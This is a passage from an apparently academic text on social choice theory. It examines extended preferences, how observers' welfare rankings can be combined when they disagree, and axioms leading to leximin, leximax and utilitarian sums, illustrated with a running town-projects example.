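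Arrow reached the same conclusion from his view that tastes and abilities are among a person's goods. If the town builds the concert hall, Ana's bundle of goods includes the hall and a love of music, while Ben's includes the hall and no interest in music. Arrow proposed that everyone has the same utility function for these complete bundles. Ana and Ben can still disagree about what to build, because each project gives them different bundles. But Arrow was not sure that observers would agree in practice. If your satisfaction depends on an inner quality I lack, I have never had the experience needed to judge it, so my judgement is partly a guess and will differ from yours.

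The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave the shortest version of the argument for agreement in *Justice et équité* (1972). If two people's preferences seem to differ, something must make them differ. Kolm counts whatever makes them differ as part of the object of their preferences, and concludes that the preferences are then "necessarily identical". Doing this for everyone in a society gives what he calls its fundamental preference, and doing it for all human beings gives human nature. Rawls notes in *Social unity and primary goods* (1982) that Kolm himself called this move tautological. A tautology holds whatever people are like, so it seems unlikely to reveal who is better off.

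### Causes and objects of preference

Broome thinks the causal argument confuses two kinds of variable that can appear in a utility function. Some variables stand for the objects of a person's preferences, and the function gives higher numbers to the objects the person prefers. Others stand for the causes of those preferences. A change in a cause may raise the number even though nobody prefers the change.

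In Broome's example, a person cares about comfort (c) and excitement (e), and comfort matters more to them as they get older. If t is their age, we can represent their preferences with this function:

U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e

We can also multiply U by 100/t, which gives:

V = log c + (100/t − 1) × log e

At any particular age, 100/t is just a positive number, so U and V rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way. Now take a comfortable life, with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and an exciting life, with 10 units of comfort and 100 of excitement. With logarithms to base 10, the two functions give these values:

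| Age | U, comfortable life | U, exciting life | V, comfortable life | V, exciting life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 9 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

On both functions, the person prefers excitement at 20, is indifferent at 50 and prefers comfort at 80. Neither function shows whether the person would like to be older, because age appears only as a cause of the person's preferences. For the comfortable life, U rises with age while V falls, so if U showed that the person likes getting older, V would show the opposite.

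The same thing happens if the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old are different people. According to U, the younger person with the exciting life is exactly as well off as the older person with the comfortable one, at 1.8 each. According to V, the younger person is far better off, with 9 against 2.25. Both functions fit everything we know about what the two people prefer and why, so we can't tell from this knowledge which of them is better off.

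Harsanyi's function F has the same problem. If we double its value whenever the causes are Ana's, the new function predicts the same choices from the same causes. Psychological laws about choice therefore give the town no reason to use the observer's table instead of one with Ana's row doubled.

Broome recognises that people often have preferences about the causes of their preferences. Many of us care about how well educated we are, for example, and our education also affects what we care about. But education's role as something we have preferences about is different from its role as a cause of those preferences. If Clara grew up among musicians, she can include Ben's different childhood when she imagines being him, but her own childhood still influences how much that life appeals to her. Broome calls it "a fantasy" to suppose, as Kolm seems to, that we escape a cause's influence by contemplating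 it.

Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's character than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character, even under the poor conditions British academics then faced. He expects that a financial adviser would prefer the reverse. Broome knows that he would value knowledge less as an adviser, but his preference between the two lives depends on the values he has now. Greaves and Lederman discuss a similar pair, an academic and a banker, and agree that adding the causes of each person's values to the description does not resolve the disagreement.

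### Losing one's own personality

Broome finds a second argument for uniformity mixed in with Harsanyi's causal one, and thinks Arrow may have used it too. If Clara took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing would remain of her own personality. So how good Ben's life would be for Clara is just how good it is for Ben, and the same is true for David. If being Ben would be better for Clara than being Ana, it would therefore also be better for David. Broome accepts the argument up to this point. But its last premise is that each person prefers whatever would be better for them, from which it follows that Clara and David must have the same preference.

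A preference-satisfaction theorist would normally defend that last step by saying that a life is better for Clara because she prefers it. Ben would then be better off than Ana because of Clara's preference, which is very hard to believe. The theorist could instead say that people tend to prefer what is good for them independently of their preferences. But people can be irrational or misinformed, so this would show at most that observers' rational and well-informed preferences coincide. Arrow and Harsanyi both accepted that limit.

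Broome doubts even the weaker conclusion. He wants to add to knowledge and the financial adviser wants an opulent life, and neither seems irrational or uninformed. He thinks lives contain different kinds of goods, which we can't always compare on one objective scale. Some lives are objectively better than others, but perhaps not every pair can be ranked. This objection is easier to resist than the one about causes, since someone who believes in a single objective scale can say that either Broome or the adviser is mistaken about value.

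*Extended preferences* (Broome 1998) aims its criticism entirely at ordinalism, the view that we can learn about people's well-being only from their preferences. Broome is confident that we can compare different people's well-being. Since he thinks ordinalism rules this out, he concludes that it is false.

### Predicting a preference

Kolm replied to Broome in 1994, apparently unpersuaded. Mongin's objection is different and grants Harsanyi much more. Suppose psychologists have discovered all the laws, and every observer can work out how far each project would satisfy Ana's and Ben's preferences. The observers might then all agree that the footpath would satisfy Ben slightly more than Ana. But this is a prediction about Ana and Ben, and observers can agree on it without all preferring to be Ben.

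Mongin adapts a fable by Jean de La Fontaine about a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. In Mongin's version, both men fully understand what the two lives are like, and each would rather have the other's. Every psychologist could predict both preferences, but the two men would still disagree about which of them it is better to be.

Mongin observes that when Harsanyi argues for uniformity, he switches from preferences to amounts of utility, which are supposed to measure how far a position satisfies someone. All observers may agree that one position provides more utility than another even if nobody prefers it. Mongin therefore doesn't think that Harsanyi simply mistook predictions for preferences. Broome objects to an earlier step in the argument. He denies that preferences and their causes determine a common scale of utility.

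### Agreement about satisfaction or welfare

Harsanyi's argument looks better if F measures how satisfied people feel. Greaves and Lederman acknowledge that he sometimes seems to have this in mind. Doubling Ana's numbers would then misdescribe her feelings, even though it wouldn't change any prediction about her choices. Observers who knew all the facts would agree on her numbers for the same reason they would agree on her height.

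A defender of this reading would have to show that felt satisfaction comes in amounts that we can compare between people, and that psychological laws determine both those amounts and people's choices. The similarity postulate would help here, because it is about feelings. The defender would also have to show that welfare consists in this kind of satisfaction, which Harsanyi did not believe. In the essay that sets out the similarity postulate, he rejects hedonism as the product of outdated psychology. He notes that when he gives a friend a present, his main purpose is to please the friend, not to get a pleasant feeling himself.

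Mongin thinks Arrow and Kolm would do best to drop preferences and treat each comparison as a claim about who is objectively better off. Arrow's first description of extended sympathy already reads this way, and Kolm confirmed to Mongin that he was concerned with well-being. We could then expect informed observers to agree, but only if well-being is objective, and defenders of this view would need a theory of what well-being is. Like Adler, they could no longer use observers' preferences to explain why one person is better off than another.

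Rawls objects to what a shared ranking of complete lives would imply about people. If Ana shared it, she would want to change her own tastes whenever this improved her position. For instance, if the town built the climbing wall, she would gladly exchange her love of music for Ben's love of climbing, since this would take her from 3 to 9. Rawls calls such people "bare persons" because they would abandon any conviction or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. He thinks they make psychological sense only on a hedonist account of what is good for people.

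Rawls imagines a society in which half the people value gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while the other half enjoy risk and rivalry. Each half finds the other's way of life distasteful, and he sees no common basis on which they could rank the two. A defender of uniformity could answer that a ranking may be correct as a measure of welfare even if nobody wants to live by it. This seems right, but a defender who says this again gives up the claim that the ranking represents everyone's preferences.

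### Simulation

The philosopher Alvin Goldman tried to justify comparisons by looking at how people ordinarily make them. To simulate someone, in the sense used in the philosophy of mind, is to pretend to have their beliefs and desires, let one's own mind react, and attribute that reaction to them. According to *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), Goldman's *Simulation and interpersonal utility* (1995) claims that people compare one another's utility by simulation and that simulation is a reliable way to do so. The 2014 paper examines the second claim.

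If the second claim is true, Clara and David will usually agree because both will usually be right, even if their own preferences differ. But the claim is hard to test because nobody can independently measure Ana's satisfaction against Ben's. A supporter of simulation would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well it predicts reported moods and choices, along with evidence that human minds work alike. The evidence from predictions is mixed, since healthy people who imagined life on dialysis expected a much worse mood than patients reported. And even if Clara simulates Ben successfully and learns how satisfied he is, she may still prefer to be Ana, as Mongin's objection implies.

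### Empathetic preferences and social evolution

The economist Ken Binmore gave a different reason to expect agreement, most fully in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998). He calls extended preferences "empathetic preferences" and asks why people would have any, given that nobody gets to choose who to be. He answers that we use them to settle everyday questions of fairness, such as how to share out chores, by considering what we would agree to if we didn't know which person we would be. People copy those who do well out of such bargains. Over time, Binmore argues, this process makes the empathetic preferences of people in a society converge, until nobody could gain by pretending to have different ones.

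Binmore's account avoids Broome's objection because he doesn't try to derive agreement from the causes of preferences. Instead, he needs evidence from history and culture that imitation leads a whole society towards one standard. Musicians and climbers might instead mostly copy their own friends and end up with two standards.

Even if a society did converge, its shared standard might not measure welfare. Binmore expects the standard to vary between cultures and to reflect people's bargaining power. Suppose music lovers have long held most of the power in the town, and everyone, including Ben, has learned to count Ana's gains and losses double. Everyone would then agree that the concert hall beats the climbing wall by 20 to 15. Their agreement could help them settle the matter peacefully, which is the kind of outcome Binmore wants to explain. But it would give Ben no reason to believe that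 Ana would really lose more from the wall than he would gain.

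## What to do when observers disagree

Suppose David uses the town's original table. A second observer, Elena, agrees with him about how Ana and Ben would each choose between the projects and between gambles on them. But she thinks everything at stake matters twice as much to Ben as David supposes, so she doubles all of Ben's numbers.

| | Concert hall (x) | Footpath (y) | Climbing wall (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
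| Ana, according to both | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben, according to David | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Ben, according to Elena | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| David's average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Elena's average | 6.5 | 7 | 10.5 |

Both observers put the climbing wall first, but David ranks the concert hall above the footpath and Elena ranks them the other way round. Asking Ana and Ben more about their preferences wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both tables are consistent with any answers they would give.

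Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, show how much freedom an observer like Elena has. They assume that the observer defers to each person's own preferences, including preferences between gambles, and is neutral about risks to welfare. A person's welfare must then equal s·u + t, where u is the person's own vNM utility, s is a positive multiplier and t is a constant. The observer can choose only s and t, which may differ for each set of preferences. Elena's numbers for Ben are twice David's (s = 2 and t = 0).

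Adler has suggested fixing s and t by finding one very good and one very bad set of circumstances in which people would be equally well off whatever their preferences. If David and Elena agreed on two such anchors for Ana and Ben, their tables would have to match, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But Elena thinks Ben gets twice as much out of anything good as David supposes, so she would probably reject David's upper anchor, and they would have the same disagreement about a different pair of lives.

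### Combining the observers' rankings

The town could look for a rule that combines everyone's views. The economist Kevin Roberts studied rules that take in each person's ranking of all the positions, including other people's, and return a ranking of policies. Kamaga (2007), in *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice*, sets out the theorem Roberts proved in 1980, which applies when there are at least three policies and the rule meets these conditions:

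- It works for every possible combination of rankings of positions.
- It always returns a complete and transitive ranking of policies.
- Its ranking of two policies depends only on how people rank the positions under those two policies.
- If everybody prefers one policy to another for themselves, it ranks that policy higher.

Every such rule has a dictator. If the dictator prefers the concert hall for himself, society must rank the hall higher, whatever anyone thinks about anyone else's position. This result resembles Arrow's theorem but is more surprising, because the third condition lets the rule use every comparison between Ana's and Ben's positions under the two policies. Extended preferences were supposed to supply the information Arrow's framework lacked. Kotaro Suzumura published another impossibility result for this setting in 1996, though Kamaga considers Roberts's the most serious.

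Roberts's rules must also work when observers think they know better than Ana what is good for her. Kamaga adds a condition against such paternalism. If one observer disagrees with Ana about which policy is better for Ana, and everyone is otherwise indifferent, Ana's view prevails. There is still a dictator under this condition, and Kamaga can even prove it from a weaker unanimity condition, which applies only when everybody thinks a policy is better for every person.

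Kamaga then relaxes transitivity, so that society may rank A level with B and B level with C but still rank A above C. A group whose members each have a veto can now replace the dictator, and if the rule treats everyone alike, the group must include everyone. The best-known rule of this kind, proposed by Sen, would rank all three of the town's projects as equally good, because Ana and Ben disagree about every pair. Kamaga finds another rule that does use people's views about one another, but only when everyone is indifferent between the options from their own position.

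Greaves and Lederman consider a different task, combining many rankings of positions into one ranking of who is better off than whom. They allow the combined ranking to be incomplete because, although a government may need a plan for every contingency, some pairs of lives may not be comparable. The rule for combining rankings must respect unanimous preferences and treat observers alike, though it may give Ana's opinion extra weight about her own life if it does the same for Ben. It must also satisfy Arrow's independence condition, applied to pairs of positions. Greaves and Lederman prove that if observers' rankings can vary freely over some set of positions, such a rule gives every observer a veto over every pair in that set, which they call being "spineless". For example, if a single observer would rather be Ana with the footpath than Ben with it, the rule can't rank Ben as better off.

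The town can't avoid this by averaging the observers' numbers. Averaging David's table with Elena's puts the hall slightly ahead of the footpath, by 6 to 5.75. But tripling every number in Elena's table, including Ana's, would put the footpath ahead, by 12.75 to 12.5, without changing any of Elena's preferences. To average the tables, the town must first decide how a point on Elena's scale compares with a point on David's, which is the original problem again, now about the observers. Greaves and Lederman point out that Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem applies here too, so having numbers instead of rankings doesn't help a rule that satisfies independence.

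Greaves and Lederman therefore recommend giving up independence. In elections, people defend it partly as a protection against strategic voting, but that defense doesn't apply here because nobody is voting. Greaves and Lederman know of no good argument for independence when the question is how observers' preferences determine who is better off.

Giving it up leaves many possible rules. The Borda rule awards each position points for its place in each observer's ranking. Greaves and Lederman object that if places in a ranking matter so much, we could skip extended preferences and compare the places of the projects in Ana's and Ben's own rankings. They see more promise in the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the overall ranking that reverses as few of the observers' pairwise preferences as possible. Suppose we add Clara, who halves Ben's original numbers to 1, 2.5 and 4.5. If the overall ranking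 may not contain ties, the rule returns David's ranking of the six positions, with his tie for first place broken either way. This seems a sensible compromise, since David's view lies between the other two. But the rule ignores strengths of preference and returns only an order, so the town can't use it to measure how large anyone's gain is. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version that works with utilities, but don't supply one.

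### Keeping only what the observers share

Adler accepts that well-informed observers may have different extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman attribute to him the rule that one position is at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it at least as high. If observers disagree about which of two positions is better, then under this rule neither is better, and they aren't equally good either.

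This works quite well for two observers. There are nine ways to pair one of Ana's positions with one of Ben's, and David and Elena agree on who is better off in seven of them. They disagree only about whether Ana with the hall is better off than Ben with the footpath, and whether Ana with the wall is better off than Ben with the hall. They also both give the wall the highest average, so a utilitarian town can build it without deciding which of them is right. When Clara is included, the observers agree on only four of the nine pairs. Clara gives the hall the highest average, so the three observers agree only that the wall is better than the footpath.

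*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) develops a general theory of such partial rankings. Pivato points out that crude comparisons are often easy. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his family are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any view of welfare. When their circumstances are similar, there may be no answer to who is better off. Pivato requires a partial ranking to follow each person's own preferences about their physical circumstances, and to allow that, whatever Zara's circumstances, some circumstances would make Juan clearly better off than her and others would make him clearly worse off.

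In one of Pivato's examples, everyone's scale has the same zero, but the units may differ by a factor that grows with the psychological distance between two people. Suppose this factor is 2 for Ana and Ben, so that Clara and Elena are at the two ends of the permitted range. With the hall, Ana is better off than Ben, since 9 is more than twice 2. With the wall, Ben is better off. With the footpath, 5 and 4 are too close to rank. He argues that comparisons this rough are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to move money from the very rich to the very poor.

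The gaps may mean that Ana or Ben is better off with the footpath and we don't know which, or that there is no fact to know. Pivato compares the second possibility to special relativity, in which some pairs of events have no definite order in time. David and Elena have a reason to keep looking for evidence if there is a fact to find, but otherwise they would both be mistaken to think that an exact scale exists.

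One way to build a partial ranking is to choose a jury and keep only the comparisons on which all its members agree. Pivato notes that requiring only a majority, or even a two-thirds majority, wouldn't work, because the jury could then judge A better off than B, B better off than C, and C better off than A.

Because the jury must be unanimous, the results depend heavily on who is on it. If the jury is the population of a medium-sized country, Greaves and Lederman think that someone will dissent about almost any pair of lives. One rational, informed person who regards education as a curse would be enough to prevent a life with more education from being better than an otherwise identical life with less. In the town, an observer who divided Ben's original numbers by ten would rank the footpath above the wall, so the residents would no longer agree about any two projects. A smaller jury of sensible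 people would avoid this, but whoever picks them needs some view about which comparisons are sensible. Relying on such a view is compatible with Pivato's theory, which isn't tied to any particular account of welfare, but not with deriving all comparisons from preferences.

### Letting each observer keep a separate ranking

The town could also stop looking for a common standard. David would say that Ana with the hall is better off than Ben with the footpath, Elena would say the opposite, and each would be expressing a personal standard. The economist Lionel Robbins held a related view. According to Pivato, he thought comparisons of welfare had no scientific content, but he accepted that they were important in economics as value judgements.

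On this approach, David and Elena can still argue, bargain or vote. But if the wall weren't available, they would recommend different projects, and neither could say that the other had misjudged how much Ben would gain. Greaves and Lederman set this option aside because defenders of extended preferences wanted to explain facts about who is better off. The approach seems reasonable for running a committee, but it doesn't explain why Zara is better off than Juan.

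### A cycle

David, Elena and Clara all accept Ana's and Ben's preferences about their own lives. Greaves and Lederman argue that if observers don't have to accept people's preferences about their own lives, a preference-satisfaction theory can contradict itself. The contradiction comes from two principles. First, a situation is better for a person exactly when that person prefers it. Second, one position is better than another if everybody prefers it.

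They again use an academic, Olga, and a banker, Neil. Each of them could work in either career while keeping their present tastes. Suppose they rank the four positions, from best to worst, like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga's ranking | Neil as an academic | Olga as an academic | Olga as a banker | Neil as a banker |
| Neil's ranking | Olga as a banker | Neil as a banker | Neil as an academic | Olga as an academic |

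Olga values scholarship so highly that she would choose an academic career even for a life with Neil's tastes, and Neil feels the same way about banking. They agree that it is better to be Neil than Olga in academia, and better to be Olga than Neil in banking. Suppose everyone else agrees with them about those two comparisons. The principles then imply that:

1. Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
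2. Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone prefers her position.
3. Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
4. Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone prefers his position.

The last step leads back to the start, so each of the four positions is better than itself. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle arises only when the rankings are combined. The acceptance principle would prevent the cycle, because Olga would have to rank Neil's banking career above his academic one.

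It is hard to show that she must. Harsanyi appealed to the idea that each person is the judge of their own interests. Greaves and Lederman reply with the example of Quinn, a diner who fully accepts that Petra should order whatever she likes. He might still prefer that, if he were Petra and had her taste for meat, he would eat fish. By Prasanta Pattanaik's argument, Quinn must imagine becoming Petra to consider her position at all. But two people can imagine the same thing accurately and react to it differently.

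### The trilemma

This leads to Greaves and Lederman's main objection to using extended preferences to compare welfare. They think each of the defender's three options has an unacceptable drawback.

One option is to keep the usual, modest requirements that preferences be consistent and well informed. Olga meets them. She knows what Neil's life is like, and she has so little regard for a banker's values that she would want them frustrated even if they were her own. The acceptance principle is then false, and the theory can avoid the cycle only by overriding somebody's preferences about their own life or rejecting a comparison on which everybody agrees, which would mean it was no longer a preference-satisfaction theory. It might imply, for example, that Neil would be better off as an academic, although he knows all about academic life and doesn't want it.

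A defender could answer by counting only the views of observers who follow the acceptance principle. Adler and Decancq build a similar requirement into their measure of welfare and defend it on grounds of autonomy. They argue that a planner who says a man is better off with what he likes less is substituting her judgement for his. This is a good reason for officials to defer to Neil, but it doesn't show that Olga's preferences are irrational or uninformed. A theory that excludes her for this reason relies on a moral principle about whose preferences should count, as well as on the preferences themselves. That may be acceptable, but the theory would still have to deal with David and Elena, who both follow the acceptance principle.

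Another option is to require more of a fully informed observer. Such an observer would know who is better off than whom, and it seems irrational to believe that one position is at least as good as another without liking it at least as much. These assumptions, together with the first of the two principles above, imply the acceptance principle. Olga would know that Neil is better off in banking, so she would have to rank his positions accordingly.

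But the same requirement makes two positions incomparable whenever two fully informed, rational observers have opposite preferences between them. Suppose David and Elena are two such observers. If Ana with the hall were at least as well off as Ben with the footpath, Elena would have to rank Ana's position at least as high, and she doesn't. If Ben were at least as well off, David would have to rank Ben's position at least as high, and he doesn't. So the two positions are incomparable. This may be the right verdict on an academic and a banker, but across a whole country it would remove nearly all comparisons between people, including the obvious ones that the theory was supposed to explain. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough, but this helps only if some of them remain.

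The last option is to require fully rational observers to prefer one position to another exactly when it is better. They then agree by definition. If Neil's life is better than Olga's, Olga is irrational to prefer her own. If the two lives are incomparable, it is irrational for either of them to prefer one life to the other.

Greaves and Lederman admit that this view is consistent but find it bizarre. We could no longer work out what Olga would prefer under ideal conditions by giving her the facts and letting her reflect, because her ideal preferences would have to match everyone else's. They might even be different if Neil had never existed, and not because she cares about him. Agreement might also require her to give up her deepest values, although part of the theory's appeal was that it judged her life by those values.

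The view is also circular. On this view, academic life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer what is better. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic. A defender might say that the ideal preferences are those that would bring everybody into agreement with the least change to their psychology. This would define ideal preferences without relying on what is better, but it is hard to see why Neil's welfare should depend on which agreement is easiest to reach.

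Greaves and Lederman conclude that defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory should find another way to compare people's welfare. One alternative uses the structure of each person's own rankings, for example by scoring everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. But this implies that if ice cream flavours are the only options, the choice matters equally to everybody, when some people plainly care more than others. The other alternative accepts, as a basic fact, that some people want things more strongly than others. Elena and David would then disagree about how strong Ben's desires are, and one of them could be right. Philosophers have done little to develop this idea, and they still need to explain how anyone could find out how strong another person's desires are.

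### Whether agreement is needed

The economist Cyril Hédoin argues that the search for uniform comparisons is hopeless and useless. He thinks moral disagreement doesn't come from a lack of uniformity. He would instead base comparisons on sympathy grounded in mutual respect and tolerance, so that each person's idea of a good life makes some room for what others think is good. He accepts that sympathy has limits and that people who compare lives this way won't all reach the same answers.

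The town's numbers partly support him. Two residents who both accept David's table may disagree about what to build. One might choose the wall because it has the highest average, while the other might choose the footpath because its worst-off resident has 4 instead of 3. David and Elena have different tables, but both choose the wall. So agreement about welfare doesn't guarantee agreement about policy, and isn't always necessary for it.

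Agreement about welfare may still be useful. If the wall became too expensive, David would choose the hall and Elena the footpath, although both rank policies by average welfare. They disagree only about how much the projects matter to Ben. Respect and tolerance might help them agree on a fair way to decide, but they still wouldn't know which project does more good.

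## Ranking policies by comparing levels: Arrow's conditions and leximin

Suppose the observers now agree only on the order of the six positions in the town's original table, where the hall, footpath and wall give Ana 9, 4 and 3 and Ben 2, 5 and 9. The numbers then only rank levels of welfare, and the size of the gaps between them has no meaning.

### Arrow's conditions restated

The rule for ranking policies now takes in one ranking of all the positions instead of a separate ranking of the policies from each person. Arrow keeps unrestricted domain and social ordering, and uses the strong form of the Pareto principle. Three other conditions are new or reworded:

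- Independence: how society ranks two policies depends only on people's welfare levels under those two.
- Anonymity: if Ana and Ben exchange their whole rows of the table, society's ranking stays the same.

- Co-ordinal invariance: society's ranking stays the same if we apply one increasing function to everybody's numbers.

Anonymity is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, but the last condition still removes the impossibility. The original framework allowed a different increasing function for each person.

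Maximin ranks policies by the level of the worst-off person. The lowest levels are 2 for the hall, 4 for the footpath and 3 for the wall, so maximin picks the footpath. In the original framework, we could add 10 to Ben's numbers alone. Ana would then have the lowest number under every project, with 9, 4 and 3, and maximin would pick the hall. Its choice would therefore depend on how we happened to write down the same information. With a shared ranking, we can no longer change Ben's row alone, because that would change who is worse off. If we apply the same increasing function to both rows, all the numbers stay in the same order and maximin still picks the footpath.

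Maximin still violates the strong Pareto principle. If better lighting on the footpath raised Ben from 5 to 7 and left Ana at 4, maximin would rank the lit and unlit paths equally. Leximin ranks the lit path higher because it breaks ties between the worst-off positions by comparing the next worst. It satisfies all of Arrow's restated conditions, and it ranks the footpath first, the wall second and the hall last.

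d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that a rule that satisfies independence and strong Pareto and covers every possible case can rank policies only by people's welfare levels. It can't treat a policy differently because the policy is a concert hall. According to *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, a weaker part of the Pareto principle is enough for this result, namely that society must be indifferent between two policies if each person is equally well off under both. So if Ben had spent years raising money for the wall, the town could count this as a reason for building it only through its effect on people's welfare.

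### Hammond's equity axiom

The axiom that leads to leximin comes from a 1976 paper by Peter Hammond. It applies when two people prefer different policies and nobody else is affected. If one of them is worse off than the other under both policies, the policy that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good.

Since x, y and z already stand for the town's projects, write p and q for any two policies. The axiom applies to persons i and j if

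u(q, i) < u(p, i) < u(p, j) < u(q, j)

and u(p, g) = u(q, g) for every other person g. Then p is at least as good as q.

The footpath and the wall fit this pattern, with Ana as i and Ben as j, because 3 < 4 < 5 < 9. The footpath is therefore at least as good as the wall. The axiom doesn't apply directly to the footpath and the hall, because Ana is the worse-off resident under the footpath and Ben is under the hall. But anonymity, together with independence and Pareto, lets us exchange the residents' levels under the hall alone. Ana then has 2 and Ben has 9, so the axiom implies that the footpath is at least as good as the hall.

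Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) gives a short proof that leximin is the only suitable rule for two people if there are at least three possible policies. Sen uses the grading principle, which combines Pareto with anonymity, and considers a case where the worse-off person's level is higher under policy p than under policy q.

1. If the better-off person's level is at least as high under p as under q, the grading principle ranks p above q.
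2. Otherwise, the better-off person does better under q. Imagine a third policy, r, that puts both people above the lower level under q but below the lower level under p.
3. By Hammond's axiom, r is at least as good as q, because it is better for the worse-off person.
4. Both people are better off under p than under r, so p is better than r. By transitivity, p is also better than q.
5. By independence, p must still be better than q when r isn't available.

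The grading principle works exactly as leximin does. If the lower levels under p and q are equal, it ranks the policies by their higher levels. If those are equal too, the policies tie.

In the town, r could be a bench that gives Ana 3.3 and Ben 3.6. Hammond's axiom makes the bench at least as good as the wall, although Ben falls from 9 almost to Ana's level and Ana hardly gains. The footpath is better than the bench for both residents, so it must be strictly better than the wall. Hammond's axiom seems modest when applied to the footpath, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that the bench is at least as good as the wall.

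### From two people to many

Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that fairness between two people extends to larger groups. If a rule satisfies independence, works for all possible welfare levels and agrees with leximin whenever all but two people are indifferent, then it agrees with leximin in every case. The same result holds with Suppes's grading principle in place of leximin.

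Adding one resident shows how this happens. Suppose Farah has 6 with the footpath and 10 with the wall. The town can get from the wall to the footpath through an imaginary project that affects only two people at each step:

| | Ana | Ben | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing wall | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Imaginary project | 3.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Footpath | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Moving from the wall to the imaginary project helps Ana and hurts Farah. Moving from there to the footpath helps Ana and hurts Ben. At each step, Ana is worse off than the person who loses, so by Hammond's axiom each move leads to an option at least as good as the one before. The footpath is therefore at least as good as the wall, although two of the three residents lose. We could add any number of residents in the same way.

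Sen thinks this is the least acceptable feature of leximin. If we don't know how large the gains and losses are, he finds it reasonable to favour the worse-off of two people, but he doubts that it makes sense to favour one person against a billion. The step from two people to many seems harmless because it relies on ignoring people who are indifferent. D'Aspremont and Gevers originally called this the elimination of indifferent individuals, a phrase Sen found "spine-chilling". He proves that, combined with independence and two-person equity, this condition also removes the influence of people who are not indifferent.

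Steven Strasnick, a doctoral student in philosophy at Harvard, reached similar results independently of Hammond. He imagined dividing society into groups and applying the rule to each group separately. His condition is that if every group ranks p at least as high as q, and at least one group ranks p higher, then society must rank p higher. When each group contains one person, this is the strong Pareto principle. When there are two groups and one is indifferent, the other decides, so the condition also lets us ignore indifferent people.

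### Leximax

Hammond's axiom builds in a preference for the worse off. D'Aspremont and Gevers dropped it, kept Arrow's restated conditions, and added only that anyone whose welfare is the same under every policy has no influence on the ranking. Only two rules meet these conditions, leximin and leximax. Leximax compares the best-off people first, then the second best off if those tie, and so on. In the town it ranks the wall first, the hall second and the footpath last.

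The reason is that all conflicts of the kind Hammond described are equivalent for a rule that uses only levels. If the town builds the footpath instead of the wall, Ana rises from 3 to 4 and Ben falls from 9 to 5. In another conflict, the worse-off person might rise from 10 to 90 while the better-off person falls from 92 to 91. Relabelling 3, 4, 5 and 9 as 10, 90, 91 and 92 turns the first conflict into the second without changing the order of the levels. A rule that favours Ana in the first conflict must therefore favour the worse-off person in the second, and a rule that favours Ben must favour the better-off person.

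The rule can't rank the two options in such conflicts as tied either. If the footpath, with levels (4, 5), tied with the wall, with (3, 9), then a project with levels (3.5, 5) would also tie with the wall, because the four levels are in the same order. The footpath would then tie with that project, even though the footpath is better for Ana and no worse for Ben.

Requiring that the best-off person doesn't always win is enough to exclude leximax. Arrow's condition of minimal equity says there must be at least one case in which someone who is better off than everybody else under both policies, and disagrees with all of them, doesn't get their way. D'Aspremont and Gevers directly stipulate that the rule isn't leximax.

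Arrow was not sure that even this condition is harmless. The philosopher Robert Nozick had stressed to him that the rest of the argument treats the best off and the worst off symmetrically. Someone could just as well require that the worst-off person doesn't always win, and arrive at leximax. So the theorem narrows the choice to two rules, but favoring the worst off needs a separate justification. The weakness of the condition can't provide one, because the reverse condition is equally weak.

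### Why levels do not support a sum

The relabelling also shows why a town that can compare only levels can't be utilitarian. If we relabel the 2 in the table as 5 as well, the totals change as follows:

| | Concert hall (x) | Footpath (y) | Climbing wall (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with the original labels | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Total with the new labels | 97 | 181 | 102 |

The footpath moves from last place to first, although both sets of labels contain the same information about who is better off than whom. Leximin ranks the footpath first in both cases because its worst-off resident is better off than the worst-off resident under either alternative.

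If the town can compare gains and losses but not levels, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that independence, strong Pareto and anonymity lead instead to ranking projects by the sum of utilities. Suppose the hall gives levels (9, 2) and an imaginary playground gives (5, 6), so both total 11. Anonymity lets us put each pair in increasing order, giving (2, 9) and (5, 6). Because only gains and losses matter, we can subtract the same amount from a person's level under both projects without changing the ranking. Subtracting 2 from the first numbers and 6 from the second leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). These are identical when reordered, so the hall and the playground must tie. By the Pareto principle, any project with a higher total is better than both.

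| | Leximin | Leximax | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, strong Pareto and anonymity | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores people who are indifferent | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimal equity | yes | no | yes |
| Needs only comparisons of levels | yes | yes | no |
| Needs only comparisons of gains and losses | no | no | yes |
| Ranking of the town's projects | y, z, x | z, x, y | z, x, y |

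Leximin and the sum of utilities therefore rest on the same ethical conditions in this framework and differ only in the information they use. Pareto and anonymity, however compelling, are not enough to justify either rule for the town without a further premise about which information on people's welfare is available.

### Rawls's difference principle

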